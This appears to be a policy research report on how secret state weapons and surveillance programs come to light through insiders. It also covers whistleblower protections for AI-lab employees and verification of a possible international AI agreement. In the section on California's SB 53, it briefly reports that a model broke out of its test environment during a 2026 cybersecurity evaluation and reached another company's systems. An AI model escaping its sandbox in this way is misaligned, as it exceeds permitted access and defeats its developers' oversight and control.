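A genuine document makes denial difficult, but a government can still say nothing. When James Clapper confirmed the phone program, he said that publishing one order without context had "created a misleading impression", according to ODNI. He also stressed that Congress and the surveillance court had approved the program. Confirming it let him defend it as lawful, which Soviet leaders could not do for a program that broke a treaty.

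Iran acknowledged the sites two days after David Albright's institute published satellite pictures of them. For the previous four months, the public had little more than an exile group's word. But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA to Visit Two 'Secret' Nuclear Sites in Iran* reports that Iran had told the IAEA in September that it was building new nuclear fuel facilities, so the pictures may only have hastened an admission that was already coming. Vanunu's photographs were at least as revealing, but Israel has never discussed them.

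Yeltsin could admit the Soviet program because he could blame it on people who were no longer in the government. Saddam Hussein stayed in power, but he too could blame someone who had gone. Six days after Kamel left Baghdad, an Iraqi minister wrote to the UN inspectors blaming him for the concealment.

A change of leader does not guarantee an admission. Israel has changed governments many times since 1986 without officially acknowledging that it has nuclear weapons. Later governments can also contradict an admission. Russian officials now describe the Soviet biological weapons program as defensive, despite Yeltsin's admission.

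A scheduled visit by inspectors can act as a deadline for a government to acknowledge a secret program. On 9 February 2003, Iran's president announced that his country would master the whole process of making and managing nuclear fuel. Iran confirmed the existence of its enrichment plant the next day, and the inspectors arrived on 21 February. Iran had postponed the visit twice, from October and then from December, so it chose when the deadline would fall.

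Iraq could not easily stall its inspectors, because the Security Council would not lift sanctions until they reported that Iraq had disarmed. Visitors with weaker rights learned much less. The British and American experts who toured Soviet laboratories in 1991 did not get an admission. At Dimona, Israeli officials walled off the lift to the underground plant before American inspectors arrived, according to a 2024 Israeli documentary cited by CNN.

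Iran's legal obligations allowed most of the delay. Iran did not have to declare Natanz until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, and it did not have to declare heavy-water plants such as Arak at all, as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) explains. The pilot plant at Natanz was due to start in June 2003. If Iran meant to use uranium there from the start, the deadline fell in December 2002, the month it publicly acknowledged the sites.

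Since 1992, the agency had asked countries to declare facilities as soon as they decided to build them. Iran accepted this rule on 26 February 2003, a few days after inspectors saw Natanz. If Iran had accepted it earlier, it would have had to declare the plant before the exiles revealed it.

Governments can make false declarations even when they are required to disclose their weapons work. The Security Council required Iraq to give a "full, final and complete disclosure" of its weapons work. In early August 1995, Iraq submitted a disclosure of its biological work that still denied putting germ agents into weapons, but it dropped that denial within two weeks. Israel has no comparable duty to disclose because it never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

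Ambiguity about its nuclear weapons preserves both Israel's deterrence and its American aid. An admission might also trigger economic sanctions or an arms embargo, CNN reports. Washington benefits too, because it can keep telling other countries not to build nuclear weapons. Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, argues that an open declaration would increase the pressure on Israel's neighbours to follow. Joaquin Castro, a Democratic congressman, thinks the silence has become "reckless and dangerous" now that the United States is fighting a war beside Israel without knowing when Israel would use the weapons.

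A government may also acknowledge a program when ambiguity is no longer useful to it. Germany hid its air force while it was weak and announced it in 1935, when Hitler's government wanted other countries to take its strength seriously. Kreiser's article had little to do with the timing.

Of these explanations, the government's own interest fits the most cases. Clapper wanted to defend a program he considered legal, Iraq wanted sanctions lifted, and Iran wanted the world to accept its plants as civilian. Israel and Russia have had little to gain from an admission. Documents and inspectors seem to have mattered mainly by making silence more damaging to the government. This reading is only plausible, because it rests on eight cases and some guesswork about motives.

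### Acting without an admission

Other governments and the IAEA often acted long before the responsible government admitted anything. The United States had Taiwan's plutonium plant filled with concrete in 1988, while Taipei was still denying that it had planned to make weapons. Britain and the United States protested to Moscow within seven months of Pasechnik's defection. Their experts were in Soviet laboratories fifteen months after he defected, about a year before Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet program. The IAEA asked Iran about Natanz within about six weeks of the exiles' press conference. Russia has never acknowledged the Novichok program, but Euronews reported that Britain imposed sanctions in July 2026 on people it linked to the agent's development.

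Denial may even have helped in Taiwan, because the government could give up the program without telling its public or China that it had existed. Admissions save time, however. According to the UN, Iraq's "greatly expedited" the inspectors' work, because they would otherwise have needed many more inspections and inquiries abroad.

Delays like these would be more serious under an agreement on AI. OpenAI released GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs, in February 2019, and GPT-4, which passed a simulated bar exam, in March 2023. That progress took 49 months, slightly less than the median delay of 51. If other countries could not respond until a government admitted breaking the agreement, that government could gain a lead of that size first. Even if it admitted the violation as quickly as Iran did, it would have four months.

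## How common is retaliation, and how many insiders stay silent?

All of these delays began when an insider spoke out, which hardly any insiders do. About six in ten of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation. Among people who exposed secret state programs, the proportion was similar or higher, and the penalties were much heavier. The number of insiders who stayed silent is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many understood what they were working on. For Dimona, the public record contains one disclosure in about 62,000 person-years of work.

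### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker drew their random sample from public lists from Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most commonly intelligence. They typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using news reports, interviews and academic articles to fill in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing and what happened afterwards.

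| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Career harmed | 43–57% |
| Career helped | 17–30% |
| At least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Final report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |

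Most of the figures are ranges because the sources lack some information. Of the 30 cases, 17 involved confirmed retaliation and three were unclear. The share is 57 percent (17 ÷ 30) if none of the unclear cases involved retaliation, and 67 percent (20 ÷ 30) if all three did. The ranges do not account for the sampling error from having only 30 cases. A standard 95 percent confidence interval covering both possibilities would run from about 39 to 81 percent.

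The figure for moral motives is high partly because people often had several motives. At least a third also bore a grudge, and about a quarter had some prospect of money. Whistleblowers have a reason to describe themselves as principled, so the two researchers checked what they said against other people's accounts. They also cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who could claim a share of any money the government recovered but still gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. That study relied on the whistleblowers' own accounts, so it is only modest support.

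Of the thirty whistleblowers, half reported the problem inside their organisation first, but nearly all eventually went outside it. Mirzayanov and Drake also reported internally before going outside. At least two-thirds of the thirty made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but in the cases with a known end date, ongoing wrongdoing lasted a median of about three years.

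Only four people on the lists sought anonymity: Thomas Tamm, Chelsea Manning, Reality Winner (who gave a classified report to The Intercept) and the source of the Panama Papers. All but the last were revealing state secrets. All four stayed anonymous at first, but Manning and Winner were later exposed. The number is probably low because people who stay anonymous rarely become famous enough to be listed. Beri and Baker also suspect that stress affected some people's judgement.

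The sample is also nearly three-quarters American and includes only disclosures that worked. The retaliation figure could be too high, because punishment makes a better news story, or too low, because the lists leave out anyone whose employer silenced them before the public noticed. The researchers collected information on colleagues who knew and kept quiet, but it was too sparse and imprecise to publish.

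### Penalties for exposing state secrets

The earlier comparison of disclosure channels covers twelve cases. Two can't be used to measure punishment for telling the truth, because nobody has identified the source on Iran and Curveball was lying. Eight of the other ten insiders suffered some penalty: criminal charges in six cases, an arrest warrant for Chang, and Kamel's death. Only Pasechnik and Alibek seem to have escaped any penalty.

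Eight out of ten is higher than 57 to 67 percent, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. Kamel may also have been killed more for deserting his father-in-law than for what he told inspectors. The difference in severity is clearer. Harassment and dismissal were the most common forms of retaliation in Beri and Baker's sample, while criminal charges were the most common among the ten state-secret insiders. Vanunu, Mirzayanov and Nikitin were all jailed.

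The two groups overlap. The NSA accounts for three of Beri and Baker's thirty cases, and Manning and Winner both went to prison. Three of the four people known to have received death threats worked for private companies. But a company can usually only dismiss or sue an employee, while a government can charge its employees with espionage and try them in secret.

### How many people could have spoken?

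To estimate how rare disclosure is, we need to know how many people could have spoken and for how long. The usual unit is the person-year, one person working on the program for one year.

The only available figure for Dimona is 2,700 employees, from Nuclear Weapon Archive. According to Glaser and Miller (2011), the reactor started up in December 1963, almost 23 years before Vanunu's story appeared.

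Staff estimates for the Soviet biological program vary widely, even those attributed to Alibek. In *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, Alibek (1998) told Congress that more than 60,000 people had worked on the program in the late 1980s and early 1990s, about 32,000 of them under him at Biopreparat. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites his estimate as about 70,000, including 40,000 at Biopreparat, of whom 9,000 were scientists and engineers. The Federation of American Scientists gives 25,000 to 32,000 for the whole program.

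The NSA kept a much more exact count, and a leaked draft report by its inspector general lists 3,033 people cleared between October 2001 and January 2007 for the surveillance program that included the phone records. The NSA employed 1,936 of them, the FBI 467 and the CIA 460, and 60 were in Congress. The number passed 190 in the first month and 500 by June 2002. The inspector general was not cleared until August 2002, so for the first ten months an employee with doubts could not have discussed the details with the agency's own watchdog.

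| Program | People | Period | Person-years | Known insiders who spoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona | 2,700 | December 1963 to October 1986 | About 62,000 | One |
| Soviet biological weapons | 25,000 to 70,000 | April 1972 to October 1989 | 440,000 to 1.2 million | One |
| NSA surveillance | 3,033 by the end | October 2001 to January 2007 | About 8,000 | At least one, probably several |

The first two rows are based on a constant workforce, which probably makes the Soviet total too high because Biopreparat took years to build. The NSA row is based on steady growth between the known dates, with nobody leaving. Its count of people is the most reliable in the table, but its count of disclosures is the least reliable because most of the newspapers' sources in 2005 and 2006 have never been identified. The row also leaves out telephone company employees and stops six years before Snowden, because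 there is no comparable list for his time.

Many of these people could not have revealed much. A driver at Dimona might have guessed what the centre made, but he could not have described how plutonium came out of the fuel. If a Soviet workforce of 60,000 had the same share of fully cleared employees as the institute Vector, 30 in 4,200, only about 430 people would have known the work's purpose officially:

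60,000 × 30 ÷ 4,200 ≈ 430

Vector may not have been typical, and many others must have worked it out. Still, probably only a small fraction of employees knew enough to be useful witnesses. Until May 2005, some people on the NSA's list knew only that the program existed.

### A disclosure rate for Dimona

Dimona is the simplest case to work through, since it has one workforce figure and one well-known disclosure:

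2,700 people × 23 years ≈ 62,000 person-years

1 disclosure ÷ 62 thousand person-years ≈ 0.016 per thousand person-years

At that rate, an employee who stayed for thirty years would have had about a one in 2,000 chance of doing what Vanunu did.

A rate based on a single event is extremely uncertain. If disclosures happened at random and at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.0004 to 0.09 per thousand person-years, or from one disclosure in 2.5 million person-years to one in 11,000.

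Ending the count in October 1986 also makes disclosure look more common, because the period stops just when somebody spoke. No other Dimona employee seems to have given the press comparable evidence since. If the workforce stayed at 2,700 until 2026, the total would be about 170,000 person-years and the rate would fall to 0.006. If only a tenth of the employees knew enough to speak, the original rate would rise to 0.16. Counting anyone who secretly informed a foreign government would raise it further.

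The Soviet figures imply a rate of only 0.0008 to 0.0023 per thousand person-years up to Pasechnik's defection. Then three scientists, including Alibek, defected within about three years, as the Soviet state weakened and collapsed. Silence also varied by employer. Issues in Science and Technology reports that the Soviet defence ministry had about 15,000 people at its five microbiological institutes, but according to Zilinskas, the insiders who revealed the program came from its civilian side, Biopreparat. The average covers 17 years and several ministries, so it doesn't show either difference.

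### Grimes's model of how secrets leak

David Robert Grimes, a physicist, tried to turn such numbers into a general rule. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that supposed conspiracies such as faked moon landings would have needed too many people to stay secret. The model gives the probability L that at least one person has exposed a secret after t years:

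L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is the chance that each of them gives it away in a year, deliberately or by accident. The expression (1 − p)^N is the chance that all of them keep the secret for a year, so φ is the chance that at least one does not. The formula treats φ as the average number of leaks per year.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out, including the NSA's PRISM program. He took the agency's entire staff of 30,000 as N and six years as t, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by then. The lowest value of p that fits is

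φ = ln 2 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.116

p = 1 − (1 − 0.116)^(1/30,000) ≈ 0.000004

That is four leaks per million person-years, or 0.004 per thousand, about a quarter of the Dimona rate. The rate was almost the same for the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, and sixty times higher for a scandal over false forensic evidence at the FBI. Grimes used the lowest of the three rates to favour the conspirators. Even at that rate, keeping the risk of exposure below 5 percent would mean limiting a secret to about 2,500 people for five years, or 1,250 for ten.

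The Soviet program is a useful test because it was large and real. With 60,000 people, the model predicts a 95 percent chance of exposure within 14 years, but the first senior scientist defected only after more than 17 years. If only the 430 people with official knowledge count, the predicted chance of exposure over those 17 years falls from 98 percent to 3 percent. The 3 percent figure is too low because Grimes calculated p by counting everyone at the NSA, but the drop shows that the prediction depends heavily on who is counted as knowing the secret.

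The formula also has mathematical problems. Because φ cannot exceed 1, it gives even a secret known to everyone on Earth a 37 percent chance of lasting a year. In the original paper, the probability that a secret had already come out fell as participants died, which is impossible. Grimes (2016) fixed the second error in *Correction*. That error does not affect calculations with a constant number of people. One critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the input values "completely unsupportable".

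### The secrets nobody knows about

A more basic objection is that all three of Grimes's examples are secrets that came out. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares this to judging toupees only by the ones you notice, which are bound to be bad. Statisticians call this survivorship bias, though here the secrets that survived are the ones missing from the data.

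A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 100 secret programs each have a 1 percent chance of exposure every year. After 20 years about 18 of them will have come out, on average after roughly ten years. Someone who knew only about those 18 and followed Grimes's method would calculate

ln 2 ÷ 10 ≈ 7 percent a year

which is seven times the true rate. The other 82 programs would still be secret, and nobody would know to include them.

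Grimes accepts that this bias may exist but thinks the cautious choices elsewhere in the model outweigh it. He also argues that even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly, but Watergate is another secret that came out, so the example has the same bias. The generous headcounts lower the estimate of p, but there is no way to tell whether they lower it enough to offset the bias. *Do conspiracies tend to fail?*, a philosophical critique of the model, quotes Coady's view that there is "no reason to believe" that conspiracies usually end in exposure.

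The model also treats each person's decision as independent of everyone else's, as does a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. But insiders respond to what their colleagues do. Uglev came forward to support Mirzayanov, and Binney and his colleagues filed their complaint together. One disclosure can lead to others, and a harsh punishment can keep a workforce quiet for decades, as Vanunu's may have done.

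## What protections and outlets do AI lab employees have now?

Most of the insiders who exposed state programs risked prison. An employee of an American AI company who reports a danger is more likely to lose their job, company shares or work visa. Since January 2026, California has protected some of these employees if they report to one of a few specified recipients. But none of the American laws written for AI companies clearly covers reports to a foreign government or an international inspectorate, and these laws would help little if the US government classified the work.

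### The 2024 dispute at OpenAI

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

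### What insiders have disclosed since

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her raising internal objections to a product launch and concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denies the accusation, and outsiders have no good way to tell which account is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation is itself a warning to her former colleagues.

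A 2025 disclosure from China is closer to what a treaty body would want to hear. Someone who claimed to work at Huawei posted a long account on GitHub of how the company had built its Pangu models. *INSIDE AI #16*, a newsletter from the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative, reports that the writer accused one team of repeatedly taking the trained weights of rivals' models, first Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and then DeepSeek-V3, and passing off the results as its own work. A research group called HonestAGI had already found a correlation of 0.927 between the parameters of one Pangu model and those of a Qwen model. Similar models usually score no higher than 0.7.

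Huawei acknowledged only that it had drawn on open-source work, which it called common practice. HonestAGI's analysis corroborates part of the story, but the newsletter describes the writer only as a "self-described" employee, so nobody had authenticated the source. The writer had also only heard from colleagues that the team trained on dirty data to hide traces of Qwen.

Other insiders have criticised how their companies are run. Tijmen Blankevoort, a researcher leaving Meta in 2025, wrote an essay describing a constant fear of reviews and dismissal in its AI division. He said managers largely agreed with him and more than 100 employees wrote to support him.

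Employees may also have reported concerns privately to the authorities. California's attorney general must publish anonymised figures on such reports every year from January 2027, so there is no public count yet.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have done so, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, though the list has probably grown since.

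The strongest protection is for "covered employees", whom the California Legislature defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of the act, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to newspapers.

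A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
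- escape the control of its developer or user.

An employee who foresaw exactly 50 deaths would not meet the threshold. The executive OpenAI dismissed would probably have got little help from these provisions, because they do not list harm to children from a product.

In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government. SB 53 would have protected the employee only if they had reasonable cause to expect a disaster on the scale described above, which a break-in at one company might not be.

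It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a court could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people who deal with catastrophic risks. Contractors and outside evaluators are not covered, though labs often rely on them to test models for dangers. Employees outside the covered group can still report violations of the law under California's general whistleblower statute. This includes violations of SB 53, which makes it illegal for a large developer to lie about its safety practices or ignore its own published safety framework.

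Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the law narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. However, the threshold was lowered from the 100 deaths or injuries set in an earlier draft.

The law gives the employees it covers fairly strong protection in court. An employee only has to show that reporting contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A judge can order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

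The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a "large" developer, takes in that much in about ten and a half minutes. A lawsuit could cost the company more. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that SB 53 does not specify what damages an employee can win, but the Institute for Law & AI thinks existing labour law already provides for them.

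Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to employees who use it, and report to their directors every quarter. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they are protected from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause for their belief. Someone who made an honest but unreasonable report could therefore be unprotected if the company identified them.

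### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's general whistleblower law partly makes up for this. According to JD Supra's *Q. As a New York employer, what do I need to know*, it covers current and former employees and independent contractors, who need only reasonably believe that the employer is breaking the law. The law also protects reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of victims. A contractor testing models in New York may therefore be better protected than one doing the same job in San Francisco.

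Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It protects the same narrow group as California's SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both laws require an anonymous internal reporting channel with the same monthly and quarterly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine says Illinois's channel goes beyond California's rules. The main addition in Illinois is another recipient for reports, the state's emergency management agency. The engrossed version of the bill, which preceded final passage, had no counterpart to California's rules on burden of proof and court orders.

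In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened a channel for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act. Under the act as passed in 2024, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches since 2 August 2026. Authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give the sender substantive feedback within three months. Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects contractors and the whistleblower's relatives. But it works through the national laws of EU members, so it would probably do little for someone fired in California.

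### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company had broken no law. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. An employee who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and companies could not force the dispute into private arbitration.

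In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In August, Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, but it was not yet law. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

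| Law | Status | People protected | What they may report | Outside recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Employees who deal with critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks, breaches of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities |
| General law (California) | In force | All employees | Violations of law | Government agencies |
| General law (New York) | In force | Employees, former employees, contractors | Violations of law, dangers to the public | Public bodies |
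| SB 315 (Illinois) | From January 2027 | Same group as SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, breaches of the act | State attorney general and emergency agency, federal authorities |
| AI Act and directive (EU) | Since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, relatives | Breaches of the AI Act | AI Office, national authorities |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Proposed | Employees, contractors | Dangers to the public or national security, violations of law | Federal government |

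### Advice, money and a proposed office

The AI Whistleblower Initiative puts employees in touch with specialised lawyers, many of whom work for free, and offers grants towards employees' legal defence. Its Third Opinion service lets employees anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. This could help someone who has seen something worrying but can't tell how serious it is.

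In July 2026 the initiative's founder and Abra Ganz, a policy researcher, published a guide for lawmakers, *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026). The guide recommends protecting "duty speech", meaning warnings that an employee gives as part of the job. Without this protection, a lab could argue that a safety researcher who reported a danger was only doing routine work and so was not a whistleblower. The guide also recommends fines set as a share of revenue and temporary permission to stay for foreign employees, who can lose their visas along with their jobs.

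An AI lab employee who blows the whistle stands to lose pay and company shares. Engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 percent, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, is equity.

Beri and Baker propose a central office that would receive and investigate reports from the whole AI industry. They want it to accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, and to have enough staff to sort the useful ones from the rest. It would also advise people who were distressed or unsure of their evidence, and could help foreign informants get visas. In extreme cases, officials could place whistleblowers in witness protection. Other whistleblower offices started slowly, perhaps because few people had heard of them, so Beri and Baker suggest compulsory training to tell employees about this one.

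They also recommend paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of any resulting fine, as American financial regulators do. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so the reward for a single violation would be at most

$1,000,000 × 10 to 30 percent = $100,000 to $300,000

That is about a year's equity for a typical Anthropic engineer, which is too little to make up for losing a career. Fines would have to be much larger for rewards to persuade many people to report. Rewards might still help those who already wanted to report but could not afford to.

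### When a company's secret becomes a state secret

The American laws described so far are written for employees who report a company to authorities at home. SB 53 does not protect a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk to the EU's AI Office, because the office is neither a federal authority nor California's attorney general. The same would be true of an international inspectorate. Luskin doubts that even a member of Congress clearly counts as a "federal authority" under SB 53. California's general law refers to a "government or law enforcement agency", and it is unclear whether a foreign agency would count.

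SB 53 has a second gap for government work, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". Luskin compares this to the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful but harmed people's health. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer, so a secrecy clause in such a contract might override an employee's right to report.

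On 3 December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The agency reportedly wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. The *Financial Times* reported that unpublished discoveries at the two companies had prompted the NSA's public warning about encryption that week.

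In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. VandeHei (2026) compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed the reports of a pause and said it was not slowing AI.

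Secrecy had good reason behind it, since a published method for breaking encryption could expose bank accounts and private messages. But restricting access also leaves fewer employees who could notice a problem and report it. The *Times* relied on people familiar with the matter, some of whom may have been insiders at the agency or the labs. SB 53 would not protect a lab employee who spoke to the newspaper.

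Under a 2009 executive order, officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if someone produced it for the government. A request from the NSA therefore does not make a lab's discovery a state secret. The lab's own research would normally remain a company secret, protected by contracts that SB 53 can partly override. If the lab did the same work for the NSA under contract, the results could be classified. One of the Espionage Act provisions that prosecutors used against Snowden covers classified information about codes and ciphers. An employee who took such information to California's attorney general could be committing a crime, even though the same report would have been legal before the NSA contract.

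### Inside a government program

If the US government ran an advanced AI project itself, its staff would fall under different laws. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects most civil servants who report a substantial and specific danger to the public, but it excludes the NSA, the CIA and other intelligence agencies. It also does not protect anyone who gives classified information to the press. A separate law protects employees of federal contractors, with an exception for work done for intelligence agencies.

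Intelligence employees and contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general under a 1998 law. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible, and the complaint can then go to the congressional intelligence committees. Later laws forbid agencies to retaliate, including by taking away a security clearance, and have covered contractors since 2018. But the executive branch enforces these protections itself, and employees generally cannot sue. Employees also have reason to be wary of this route because Drake's prosecution relied partly on papers connected with his help to an official audit.

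It is also unclear whether a breach of an AI agreement would qualify as an urgent concern. The 1998 law covers serious violations of law but excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". A ratified treaty is part of American law, so breaking one might count. If the agreement were only a political commitment, officials could dismiss the complaint as a disagreement over policy. Even if the inspector general accepted the complaint, the information would go to Congress, and the other countries in the agreement would have no right to see it.

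## How far do these cases carry over to AI lab whistleblowers?

An international agreement on AI would need people willing to report their own government as well as their employer, which is much closer to what Pasechnik and Chang did. The historical lessons carry over fairly well to an engineer who can direct inspectors to a large data centre, but they give much less reason to hope that someone would expose a small research team that a government has chosen and isolated.

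### What the proposals ask of insiders

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each meant to detect violations on its own. Three layers use hardware: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence work. States could start a whistleblower program while engineers were still developing the hardware, but nobody knows how reliable the program would be.

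The proposed program depends on regular private visits. Encrypted messages may not protect an employee whose government has tampered with their computer or put a camera in the room. Each state would therefore have to periodically send relevant staff to a nearby building that the verifying body controls. All visits would be the same length, so that a long conversation would not expose a whistleblower.

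During the visit, employees could read what their employer had declared about their own work and say whether it was accurate. An engineer could then expose a violation without knowing there was one. This would have helped with the Soviet biological program, which told most of its staff that their work was civilian. A scientist there would only have needed to notice that a declaration did not match the laboratory's work.

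The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would protect employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report in good faith, along with their families and close associates. States could not dismiss, prosecute, threaten or imprison them for reporting, and non-disclosure agreements would not bind them. Mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the agreement. States would also have to offer asylum or humanitarian protection, provide travel documents and arrange safe transit. A related model treaty contains nearly identical terms.

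Scher, a co-author of the MIRI draft, would also pay whistleblowers, on the model of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft does not promise payment, partly because governments might see it as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls whistleblower programs "likely to be effective", but their precedents come mainly from domestic regulation, with few from arms control. As MIRI's draft acknowledges, nothing in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or its inspection system protects an informant from their own government.

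### Evidence that outsiders can check

Vanunu brought photographs and production figures. An engineer from a hidden data centre could bring its address, the number of chips, the length of a training run and photographs of the server racks. Experts could then check the engineer's account much as physicists checked Vanunu's.

Suppose an engineer said that 1,000 H100 chips had carried out 10^24 operations, the point above which MIRI's draft would ban a training run. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a common training format, and Baker and colleagues note that developers often achieve around half the theoretical maximum. The run would have taken

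10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 2 million seconds ≈ 23 days

By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, the chips would have drawn about one megawatt throughout the run. If the engineer said it took two days, or electricity records showed a tenth of that power, something in the story would be wrong.

Consistent figures are weaker evidence now than in 1986, when a hoaxer would have had to understand reactor physics to produce them. Today a hoaxer could ask a chatbot to make the numbers agree. Investigators would need to check the story against records the informant could not have altered, such as electricity bills and chip sales.

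The nearest equivalent to Snowden's court order would be a written instruction to start an undeclared training run, or a log that contradicted an official declaration. The US government confirmed Snowden's document, but a government that had broken a treaty would be more likely to call a leaked document fake. People would find that easier to believe now that AI can produce convincing text and images. Software could also help a forger avoid mistakes like the wrong weekday in the Niger uranium papers.

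*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will spread so much disinformation and noise that human sources will become more important. Investigators can ask a person follow-up questions, which they cannot do with a photograph. But Curveball was a human source too, and his story lasted four years before American officials questioned him properly.

Cryptography could make some documents much harder to dispute. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters computed from a file. When a state declared a training run, it could register a file by giving verifiers the file's string. If an insider later provided a file that matched the string, verifiers would know that the state had registered that exact file. This would not authenticate files from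 a secret project, because the state would never have registered them.

The rules might also keep insiders from handing over their best evidence. To protect commercial and military secrets, Baker and colleagues would let whistleblowers describe a violation but not take models, data or code outside a secure system. Harack and colleagues consider a stricter arrangement in which each visitor sends a single yes or no, and verifiers see only the combined answers. This would protect identities well, but a "yes" would not tell inspectors where to go.

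### A second source

Mirzayanov and Pasechnik both had other scientists to back them up, but those scientists came from the same secret programs.

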